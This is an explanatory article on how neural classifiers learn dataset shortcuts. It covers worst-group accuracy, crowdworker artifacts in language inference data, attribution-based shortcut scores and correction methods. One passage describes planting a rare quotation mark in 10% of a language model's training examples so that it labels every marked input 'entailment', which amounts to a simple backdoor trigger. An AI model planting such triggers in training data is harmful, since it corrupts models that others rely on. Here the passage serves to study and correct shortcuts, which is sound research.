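# How neural classifiers come to rely on dataset-specific shortcuts instead of the intended evidence

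## What a shortcut is and how reliance on one is measured

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task using a pattern its makers did not intend it to use. A network may label photographs of cows correctly by relying on the grass they usually stand on, and then fail on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks (fixed tests used to compare models) but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Other names for the problem include spurious correlation, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The last is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' faces, and could not answer when he could not see a face.

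A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. In a neural network, that function contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the network predicts labels for a small batch of examples whose true labels are known, and a formula called the loss gives a single number that is larger when the predictions are worse. Calculus gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and one gradient step moves every parameter a little in its direction. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, often hundreds of steps or more. A checkpoint is a copy of the network that researchers save during training so they can test it at that stage. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set and does nothing to correct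 for shortcuts.

The loss depends only on the predictions, so two rules that make the same predictions on the training set get the same loss, however they arrive at them.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of a shortcut by training a small network with three fully connected layers to distinguish images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the images by the position of the shapes and could not tell the shapes themselves apart.

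At least three rules fit those training images. A classifier could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Most people would use shape, but nothing in the images or labels marks it as the right answer. *Shortcuts*, an essay version of the paper published in The Gradient, concludes that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape.

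The network's architecture, not the data, tipped it towards position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, is by design unable to take this shortcut. They list four factors that together determine which rule is easy to learn: the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation procedure.

Which evidence is correct depends on what the classifier is intended to do. If the makers had wanted it to detect corners, position would be the right evidence and shape the distraction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same point about photographs of birds, where the background is irrelevant to identifying the kind of bird but is the right evidence for identifying the habitat.

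That intention is often vague. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers to find out what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. In statistics the word means non-causal, but only 12 of the papers used it that way. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to hold on new data; 104 objected that it is irrelevant to the task, 80 that it is harmful, and 53 that a human would not use it (a paper could count more than once). One example in the review is a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, from ImageNet, a large public image collection. The label is "tench", so only the fish counts as relevant, although the photographer may have meant the angler to be the subject.

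### Cues, shortcuts and two ways to go wrong

The features that the makers want a prediction to rest on are the *intended evidence*. A *spurious cue* is any other feature that goes along with the label in a particular dataset. It becomes a *shortcut* only when a trained model relies on it, and the difference matters, because a dataset can be full of spurious cues that a given network ignores. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, keeps the two apart formally. A label *y* and an attribute *a* form a spurious correlation if

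P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

that is, if knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label; the attributes that the model exploits are then a subset of those that qualify. Taken alone, the formula would also let in the shape of a star, which predicts the label "star" perfectly well. The makers' intention has to come from outside the mathematics.

Other definitions differ, and as recently as May, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) stated that the field has no unified one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that, during training, the spurious feature carry information about the label that the core feature lacks, and that it stop doing so once the model is in use. This definition is strict enough to exclude position in the stars-and-moons images, because shape already determines the label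 and position adds no information.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two problems behind this mismatch in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Sometimes the cue does improve predictions on the training distribution. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The surgeons may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the best possible predictor on such data has to use the ink. In other cases, including the stars and moons example, the intended evidence would work as well as the cue, and training picks one of many equally good rules more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. More data of the same kind does not solve either problem.

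### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

The standard check on a classifier is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. This catches a network that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the shortcut correlated with the label in both parts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, usually share the correlation too. When they do, choosing the version with the best validation accuracy does not remove the shortcut either.

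Accuracy on held-out data reveals little about which rule a model has learned. D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same systems while changing only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The resulting models were equally accurate on held-out data but performed differently on tests of specific behaviours. This happened in every application the researchers tried, including computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records.

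Where a cue comes from affects how hard it is to remove. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like cows and grass, from those that data collection introduces, like a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class. Adding pictures from a second photographer might break the link between the signature and the class, but those pictures would still tend to show cows on grass.

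### Counting by group

Suppose 5% of the stars and moons had been placed in the wrong corners. Most images would then be *aligned examples*, in which the spurious cue points to the correct label, and the rest would be *conflicting examples*, in which it points to a wrong one. The *minority share*, ε, is the fraction of training examples that are conflicting, here 0.05. The smaller ε is, the stronger the spurious correlation. The table gives invented results for a classifier tested on 1,000 images, 5% of them conflicting.

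| Group | Cue and label | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star in a star corner | aligned | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Moon in a moon corner | aligned | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Star in a moon corner | conflicting | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Moon in a star corner | conflicting | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| All images | | 1,000 | 959 | 95.9% |

Average accuracy is 959 out of 1,000, or 95.9%. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst, is 40%. A rule that used only the corner would get 950 images right, for an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. The classifier in the table gets almost half of the conflicting examples right, but its average accuracy is less than one percentage point higher than that rule's.

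Real gaps can be about as large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender is the spurious cue and blond men are rare (1,387 of 162,770 training images). Average test accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. They found smaller gaps with backgrounds in bird photographs and with negation words in pairs of sentences. On the training set, the same networks classified at least 99.9% of the worst group correctly. The networks had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that carried over to new ones, so worst-group accuracy has to be measured on held-out data.

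The measure has two weaknesses. Someone has to know the cue to form the groups, and the groups that matter are small, so a difference of one star in the table changes the worst-group figure by five points. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models was unreliable when the validation data had too few minority examples.

A network can also do badly on a group for reasons unrelated to the cue, so a gap between groups is only a reason to suspect a shortcut. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) trained each network twice, once normally and once with extra weight on the small groups, which penalises use of the cue. They then took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two networks gave to the true labels in the worst group. A large positive value means that discouraging the cue helped a lot. The value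 was 2.39 for the celebrity faces but −0.15 for MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, even though accuracy on MultiNLI varied considerably between groups. Another correction method gave almost identical results, which makes it less likely that the extra weight had simply failed to discourage the cue.

### Four kinds of measurement

The most direct evidence of reliance comes from removing the cue or breaking its link to the label. Researchers can test only on examples where the cue conflicts with the label, build a new test set in which the two no longer go together, or edit a single input and compare the predictions before and after. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used the editing approach on hand X-rays in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age on images in which a hospital tag marked one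 age group, then added the tag to other images and counted how often the prediction switched to that group. They classed a network as reliant on the tag if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. Because only the tag changed, it must have caused the switch. But researchers can only test a cue this way if they already suspect it. Larger edits, such as cutting out a whole background, also produce images unlike any in training, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

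Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, typically as a heat map over the image. A heat map can highlight an obvious cue such as a hospital tag, but it may not reveal a shortcut that nobody already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues tested several attribution methods on networks whose shortcuts they already knew. The methods picked up a visible tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but they did worse on a blurred background, which is a subtler cue, and sometimes pointed to a cue that the network was not using. In a study with 200 participants, no method helped people who had not been told about the possible cues. Among those who had been told, heat maps did not help, but a technique that tests for a concept the user names in advance did. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds that some cues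 are invisible to people. For example, networks can predict sex from brain scans in which clinicians generally cannot point to the features responsible.

Decoding tests what information a network's layers contain. Researchers freeze the network, record one layer's activity on many inputs, and train a simple linear classifier to predict some property from that activity, such as whether the image shows a star. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. Detecting unused information is partly an advantage when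 studying shortcuts, because a network that labels images by their corners may still have learned shape, and a test of its predictions alone could miss that.

The order in which a network learns its examples shows when it began using a cue, so researchers test successive checkpoints separately on aligned and conflicting examples. With two classes, a network that follows the cue alone scores near 100% on the aligned examples and near zero on the conflicting ones, well below chance. If the score on conflicting examples rises later, the network has begun to use other evidence. Li and colleagues saw this kind of sequence with coloured digits, where the network learned colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later. Some detection methods depend on this sequence and look for shortcuts in a network's early predictions, but this can fail. In experiments on bird photographs, *Shortcut Features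 as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found one shortcut that the network learned faster than the true label and another that it learned more slowly. A search limited to the earliest checkpoints would have missed the slower one. Early in training, the network gave every image the same label, because land birds were in the majority and their frequency itself acted as a shortcut.

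## Words that give away the label in language inference data

In natural language inference, a classifier takes one sentence, the premise, as true and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, must also be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be either (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. The intended evidence is the relation between the sentences, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal the label.

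In two large datasets, the wording of the second sentence often gives away the label. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs, and MNLI (called MultiNLI in the previous section) has about 393,000 for training. For both datasets, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, were given a first sentence and asked to write three second sentences, one for each label.

### The crowdworkers' habits

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the crowdworkers developed habits for each label. To write an entailment, they often made the first sentence vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "sad". For a contradiction, they used "no", "nobody" or "never", or "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. The example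 with the dogs, which comes from the SNLI instructions, contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, so it may have encouraged some of these habits. Length was also a clue to the label. In SNLI, half of the second sentences with 12 or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. To test how well they predict the label, the researchers trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always gives the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

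Gururangan and colleagues tested whether classifiers with access to both sentences used these artifacts. They split each test set into the examples that the one-sentence classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), then tested three stronger networks on both parts. The best network scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Some hard examples may be hard for reasons unrelated to artifacts, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. The networks must also have learned something beyond what the one-sentence classifier did, since a network that simply copied it would have scored zero on the hard part.

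The link between negation and contradiction comes from how crowdworkers made the data. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this link is absent from text that people produce under more natural conditions. Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers given only the second sentence also did well when a language model had written it. They transferred better to data from other language models than to SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar patterns.

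Deleting the easy examples from the training set does not fully solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailment examples, and its absence from contradictions becomes a new artifact.

### Ranking words by local mutual information

Much of the case that text classifiers learn shortcuts early comes from Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), who reported in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* that networks pick up shortcuts in the "very early few iterations" of training. Their main network was BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. They added a classification head, a new, smaller network that turns BERT's output into one of three labels. They trained this model on MNLI and on FEVER, a dataset for deciding whether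 a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither.

Du and colleagues first ranked words by how strongly they go with each label, using local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the share of all word occurrences in the training set where the word is *w* and the example has label *y*. The fraction compares how common the label is when the word is present with how common it is overall, so the logarithm is zero for a word that carries no information about the label. The factor in front gives frequent words more weight.

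The table shows invented counts for the contradiction label in a training set of one million words in which the three labels are equally common.

| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | Share | Log of the ratio | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 0.59 | 0.00353 |
| unicycle | 20 | 19 | 95% | 1.05 | 0.00002 |
| the | 60,000 | 21,000 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.00102 |

"Unicycle" is the best clue to the label when it appears, but it hardly ever appears, so "not" has an LMI about 180 times as high. Even "the", which leans towards contradiction by less than two percentage points, scores about 50 times higher than "unicycle". (Du and colleagues describe the denominator of p(w, y) as the number of unique words, which would not give a true probability. The choice rescales every score equally, so the ranking stays the same.)

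A few words have high LMI scores, and a long tail of others have scores near zero. Du and colleagues call the top 5% of words the head. It consists largely of function words, negations, numbers and punctuation, while most of the words that carry a sentence's particular content are in the tail.

### Scoring each word's contribution

Du and colleagues used an attribution method called integrated gradients to find out which words the network used. The simplest attribution method takes the gradient, which is how much the predicted probability changes when an input changes slightly. This fails when the network is already certain. Suppose an output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason for the output.

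Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from an empty input and moving to the real one in small steps, averaging the gradient along the way:

g(x) = (x − x₀) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f(x₀ + (k/m)(x − x₀)) / ∂x

In this formula, *x* is the real input, *x₀* is the empty input, *f* is the predicted probability of the true label, and *m* is the number of steps, which Du and colleagues set to 50. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

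The network represents each word as 768 numbers, so the method produces 768 scores per word. Du and colleagues treated these scores as a vector and used its length, which is never negative, as the word's overall score. A word that pushed the prediction away from the true label can therefore score as high as one that pushed towards it.

They also applied the method only to the classification head. The head receives BERT's output, in which the numbers for every word already combine information from both sentences. A high score for "not" means that the numbers at that position mattered, but those numbers may also reflect what "not" was negating, or whether the first sentence said the same thing.

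### From two scores to one shortcut degree

Du and colleagues gave every training example two scores. The first is 1 if either of the two words with the highest attributions is in the head of the LMI ranking, and 0 otherwise.

The second compares the network after one epoch with the same network at the end of training. If the two predict different labels for the example, the score is 0. If they predict the same label, the score is the cosine similarity of their attributions, which is 1 when the words have the same relative importance at both times and lower when importance has shifted to other words. For a three-word input, attributions of (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) after the first epoch and (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) at the end have a similarity of 0.99. If the final attributions were (0.8, 0.3, 0.2), the similarity would be 0.39. The idea is that the network learns shortcuts early and keeps using them, so its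 attributions on examples with shortcuts should hardly change.

Adding the two scores and rescaling the sum to run from 0 to 1 gives the example's shortcut degree.

### What the attributions showed

In MNLI, the word with the highest attribution was in the head for 25.3% of training examples, and at least one of the top three words was in the head for 66.0%. In FEVER, the figures were 10.8% and 31.4%. Du and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference for shortcut words, but they do not report how often a randomly chosen word would be in the head. Although the head is only 5% of the vocabulary, it contains many of the most common English words, which make up much of an ordinary sentence. Randomly chosen words might well be in the head at least 25.3% of the time.

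The attributions also fell mostly on one sentence. In MNLI, the top word was in the second sentence for 75.8% of entailments, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral examples. In FEVER, it was in the crowdworker-written claim for 83.8% to 99.9% of examples, depending on the label.

Part of this pattern could come from the attribution method. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on meaningless strings of 20 tokens, such as random full stops and commas, with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased method should have spread its top scores evenly over positions and tokens. None of the six methods they tried did so consistently. On a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (as uneven as possible), integrated gradients in the form given above scored 0.17 to 0.31 for positions in BERT, and 0.04 to 0.19 for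 particular tokens. Some of this unevenness may come from the networks, since results differed between BERT and ModernBERT.

Kamp and colleagues found that BERT's attributions on real sentences about causes and effects favoured the end of the input. In MNLI the crowdworker's sentence comes last, so this tendency may have inflated Du and colleagues' figures. It cannot explain their results on FEVER, where the claim comes first. They also have evidence there that does not depend on attributions. A network given only the claim scored 67.2%, compared with 85.1% when given both parts, while one given only the evidence scored 28.6%, which is below chance.

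### Does the network learn the shortcut first?

Du and colleagues tested when a network learns shortcuts by splitting MNLI's training examples into an easy half with high shortcut degrees and a hard half with low ones. They trained BERT for one epoch with the easy half first, and again with the hard half first, checking its performance on validation data ten times during the epoch. With the easy half first, accuracy rose over the first five checks and fell once the hard examples began. They concluded that in normal training, with the examples shuffled, a network also learns the shortcut examples first.

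This conclusion follows partly from how the examples were split. The shortcut degree includes agreement with the first-epoch network, so the easy half contains many examples whose predictions had settled by then, whatever evidence the network was using. If the network had learned early that dogs are animals and kept using that fact, this would also have raised an example's shortcut degree.

BERT's own parameters were also fixed during these checks. Du and colleagues trained only the new head for the first epoch, because its random starting values might otherwise have damaged what BERT had learned in pretraining. The curves therefore show how fast a new head can use existing features, but they give little evidence about the order in which BERT changes those features once its own parameters are trained.

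The checks are also too far apart to show what happens in the first few iterations. They come every tenth of an epoch, which is about 39,000 examples, or more than 1,200 gradient steps if each step uses 32 examples. Because the validation data share the artifacts, only separate curves for aligned and conflicting examples would show which evidence the network had started to use.

The weaker finding that remains is that some examples improve the network's validation accuracy quickly, and its predictions and attributions on them change little afterwards. Du and colleagues also saw the network learn shortcut examples early with a second optimiser, so the pattern does not depend on one update rule. This pattern fits early shortcut learning, but it would also fit a network that first learned the simplest cases of the intended evidence. A more direct test would be to choose a cue in advance, such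 as negation, and track contradictions and non-contradictions that contain it over the first few hundred steps, with all of BERT's parameters free to change.

### A planted quotation mark

Du and colleagues have much firmer evidence that a network can come to rely on a cue. They added an unusual quotation mark to the start of the second sentence in 10% of the entailment examples in MNLI's training set, about 13,000 pairs. They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the altered set and tested it on hard examples that all had the mark. It labelled every one "entailment", so it got all the entailments right and every other example wrong. On ordinary test examples without the mark, its accuracy was 81.96%, almost the same as a network trained on clean data, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the shortcut.

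The planted mark was an extreme cue because it rarely appeared elsewhere in the data, which left almost no conflicting examples to reduce the network's reliance on it. Negation words in MNLI are far less reliable cues. The experiment also does not show when the network began to rely on the mark.

### Correcting for the shortcut degree

The shortcut degree was meant to be useful as well as descriptive. Du and colleagues used it in a correction method called LTGR, short for Long-Tailed distribution Guided Regularizer. They first train a network in the ordinary way and record the probability *pⱼ* it gives to each label *j*. For an example with shortcut degree *b*, they then soften these probabilities:

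sⱼ = pⱼ^(1−b) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−b)

When the shortcut degree *b* is 0, the first network's probabilities stay the same, and when *b* is 1, every label gets one third. With a shortcut degree of 0.8, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. A second network with the same design then learns from a mixture of these softened probabilities, weighted 0.8, and the true labels, weighted 0.2. The softened probabilities discourage the second network from being confident on examples where the first probably used a shortcut.

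The method helped a little on the quotation-mark data, raising accuracy from 0% to 30.45% on marked contradictions and from 0% to 17.53% on marked neutral examples. Du and colleagues also tested BERT on MNLI's hard examples and on HANS, a set of 30,000 artificial pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. For instance, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". A network that predicts entailment from shared words alone gets half of HANS right, because half of the pairs are entailments.

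| Training of BERT | MNLI | Hard MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.20% | 75.38% | 52.17% |
| LTGR with both scores | 84.39% | 77.12% | 58.03% |
| LTGR, head score only | 84.28% | 76.56% | 57.12% |
| LTGR, cosine score only | 84.35% | 76.51% | 56.39% |
| LTGR, scores shuffled between examples | 84.18% | 73.66% | 55.28% |

In the last row, the shortcut degrees were assigned to the wrong examples, yet HANS accuracy still rose by 3.1 points, just over half of the full gain of 5.9. Softening the targets therefore seems to help on HANS even when it has nothing to do with shortcuts. The hard MNLI examples are better evidence for the scores, since shuffled scores lowered accuracy there by 1.7 points and the real scores raised it by about as much. So the shortcut degree measures something useful, but the improvement on HANS is poor evidence that it measures reliance on shortcuts.

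HANS is also an imperfect test of reliance on shared words. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compared it with pairs from MNLI in which more than 80% of the second sentence's words also appear in the first. On the non-entailments, BERT scored 12.9% on the HANS pairs and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs, while the larger RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. The HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice and words like "probably", so a network can fail on them because the grammar is unfamiliar.

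### The argument that every telltale word is an artifact

So far "artifact" has meant a word that crowdworkers used too often with one label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a much broader definition in *Competency Problems*, which counts any correlation between a single word and a label as an artifact.

Gardner and colleagues use film reviews as an example. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable reviews, but someone who knows English would not call a review favourable because of that word alone, since the writer might be sarcastic or have put "not" before it. Because meaning comes from how words combine, a dataset that tests understanding should make each word on its own uninformative about the label. If there are two labels, both should be equally likely whichever word is present. Gardner and colleagues call tasks with this property competency problems.

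They also explain why real datasets fall short. Imagine that a crowdworker thinks of examples at random but discards some of those in which a word goes with the "wrong" label, with probability *r*. Among the examples that contain the word, half started with the favoured label and all of those survive, while only a fraction 1 − *r* of the other half does. The favoured label's share becomes 1/(2 − *r*). A worker who discards one in five such examples pushes it from 50% to about 56%. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 50%. It only makes the imbalance easier to detect, as their test statistic shows:

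z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the share of the word's *n* occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third for SNLI. The cut-off for *z* is about 5 after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. In the invented table above, "the" has a *z* of 8.7, so it is an artifact by this standard.

Weak correlations of this sort seem to affect networks. Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest *z* for each label and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word to a trained network as its only input. For SNLI, the predicted probability of a label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher with its high-*z* words than with its low-*z* words. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that a network may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

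One objection to requiring that no single word predict the label is that almost no natural text could meet this standard. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, built a toy grammar for reviews such as "the pizza was amazing". For both the verb and the adjective to be uninformative, reviewers would have to use negation exactly half of the time in favourable and unfavourable reviews alike, so that "wasn't disappointing" was as common as "was delicious". Even then, adding "not" to a review would reverse its meaning. Conversely, "pizza" may correlate with praise because reviewers like pizza, even though changing it to "sushi" would not change the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that identifying which words matter takes knowledge of the task, since correlation alone cannot show this.

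Joshi and colleagues point out that a good classifier has to use negation words, and goes wrong only when it uses nothing else. Removing "not" from "The differential will not grow", for example, may mean the sentence no longer contradicts the premise. By contrast, changing a director's name in a film review should never change the answer. The researchers planted a similarly irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks that usually went with the neutral label, and compared it with word overlap. When they erased the exclamation marks from a network's internal features, the network did about as well as before. When they erased word overlap, its accuracy fell sharply on the group they tracked, which included pairs with high overlap but no entailment. The network needed to combine overlap with other evidence.

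Balancing the data word by word may not remove shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an example training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, yet a classifier can memorise the pairs and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing pairs and longer combinations of words could remove such shortcuts, but balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves the classifier nothing to learn from.

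Gardner and colleagues grant that someone building a useful sentiment classifier should let it use "amazing", and they reserve their standard for testing whether a machine understands language. The standard makes sense as an ideal for that narrower purpose, but it is too broad as a definition of a shortcut, because it counts words that a competent reader needs and applies whether or not the network relies on them.

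### Testing whether a network uses the words

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, addresses that last question for each cue separately. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether an example has the pattern. Statistical tests on 5,000 MNLI examples reduced 625 proposals to 10 that correlate with a label. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, and the researchers measure how much the network's prediction changes. In a check of 100 rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

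BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa, a similar network with more pretraining, relied on six. Removing negation words from the second sentence lowered BERT's predicted probability of contradiction by 7.9 points on average, and removing word overlap between the sentences lowered its predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. These figures are upper limits on each cue's effect, because a rewrite often removes several cues at once.

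The cue most strongly linked to its label was a word like "always" in the first sentence together with one like "never" in the second. It multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten, but the test did not confirm an effect for either network. Removing it still lowered the prediction by an average of 7.4 points, close to the figure for negation. The cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

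The results for film reviews are relevant to the "amazing" example. Groups of words such as "stupid" and "crap", or "superb" and "excellent", multiplied the odds of their label by about five on average. When the rewrites removed these words but kept the sentiment, BERT's predictions changed by less than one percentage point. The words would fail Gardner and colleagues' test, but BERT did not depend on any one group of them. The experiment used one training run on each of two review datasets.

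The most successful correction method on HANS in *UNMASK* was a version of product-of-experts training. The basic method starts with a limited model that sees only the suspected cues or only the second sentence. Training multiplies the main network's probabilities by that model's. The main network gains little from repeating the limited model's correct answers, so it learns mostly from the other examples. At test time, the main network works alone. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. The results varied by about 4 points across three training runs, more than the 2.8-point difference between LTGR's real and shuffled scores in Du and colleagues' table.

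Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained on SNLI with a simpler variant that gives less weight to examples on which a one-sentence model is confident. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.30% to 89.10%, while agreement with the one-sentence model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. A perfect classifier would agree with the one-sentence model exactly as often as that model is right, so the 45.00% should be compared with that model's accuracy. Mathew gives two figures for this accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%. The first cannot come from the same test, because two models that are right 57.7% and 89.1% of the time must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of examples, which is more than the reported 45.00%. If the second figure is correct, the corrected network agrees with the one-sentence model about as often as a perfect classifier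 would.

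## Coloured digits: when a biased dataset harms the classifier and when it does not

Nobody can be certain which sentence pairs in MNLI are aligned and which are conflicting, because the crowdworkers' habits left many overlapping cues. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting their own cue. A common choice is Colored MNIST, which adds colour to MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape is the intended evidence and its colour is the spurious cue.

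In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) paired each of the ten digits with a different, randomly chosen colour. They painted most images of a digit in its paired colour, with slight variations in shade, and the rest in one of the other nine colours. If 3 is paired with red and 7 with blue, a red 3 is an aligned example and a red 7 is a conflicting one. They also built Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cars. The cue is the type of image damage, such as fog, snow or pixelation, and each kind of object usually has its own.

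The unbiased test set contains every combination of digit and colour equally often, so 10% of its images are aligned and 90% are conflicting. A network that relied on colour alone would get 10% right.

### Swapping the label and the cue

Nam and colleagues trained networks on data with a minority share of 1%, then swapped the roles of digit and colour, so that the network had to name the colour, with the digit as the cue. The table compares accuracy on the unbiased test set with that of networks trained on unbiased data.

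| Label | Cue | Biased training | Unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Object | Damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Damage | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The correlation between digit and colour is equally strong whether the network is trained to recognise digits or colours, but it harmed only digit recognition. Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on the unbiased test set, and *benign* if it does not. Their explanation is that the network learns colour more easily than shape, so it can come to rely on colour when trained to recognise digits, but does not rely on shape when trained to recognise colours.

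The network still learned about shape even with the malignant bias. It classified 44.83% of the conflicting images correctly, while a rule based only on colour would have got none right.

The explanation is weak in one respect, because the swap experiment does not measure ease separately. The researchers infer that colour is easier from the harm it does. They tried to vary the ease of the cue, with mixed results. Reducing the variation in shade tenfold left accuracy on digits at about 50%, perhaps because the colours were already easy to tell apart. Making the image damage more severe lowered accuracy on objects from 35.37% to 22.72%, as the explanation predicts. But severe damage also hides the object, which makes the intended evidence harder to use.

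### Loss on aligned and conflicting images

Nam and colleagues also tracked the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting images. When the bias was malignant, the loss on aligned images fell quickly to near zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only once the aligned loss was close to zero. When the bias was benign, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

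The rise in loss is the most informative part. The loss here is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers. It equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the true label. An untrained network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 on every image. Suppose it then learns that red means 3, and gives 3 a probability of 99% on every red image. Its loss on a red 3 falls to 0.01. If the remaining 1% is split evenly among the other nine digits, its loss on a red 7 rises to about 6.8.

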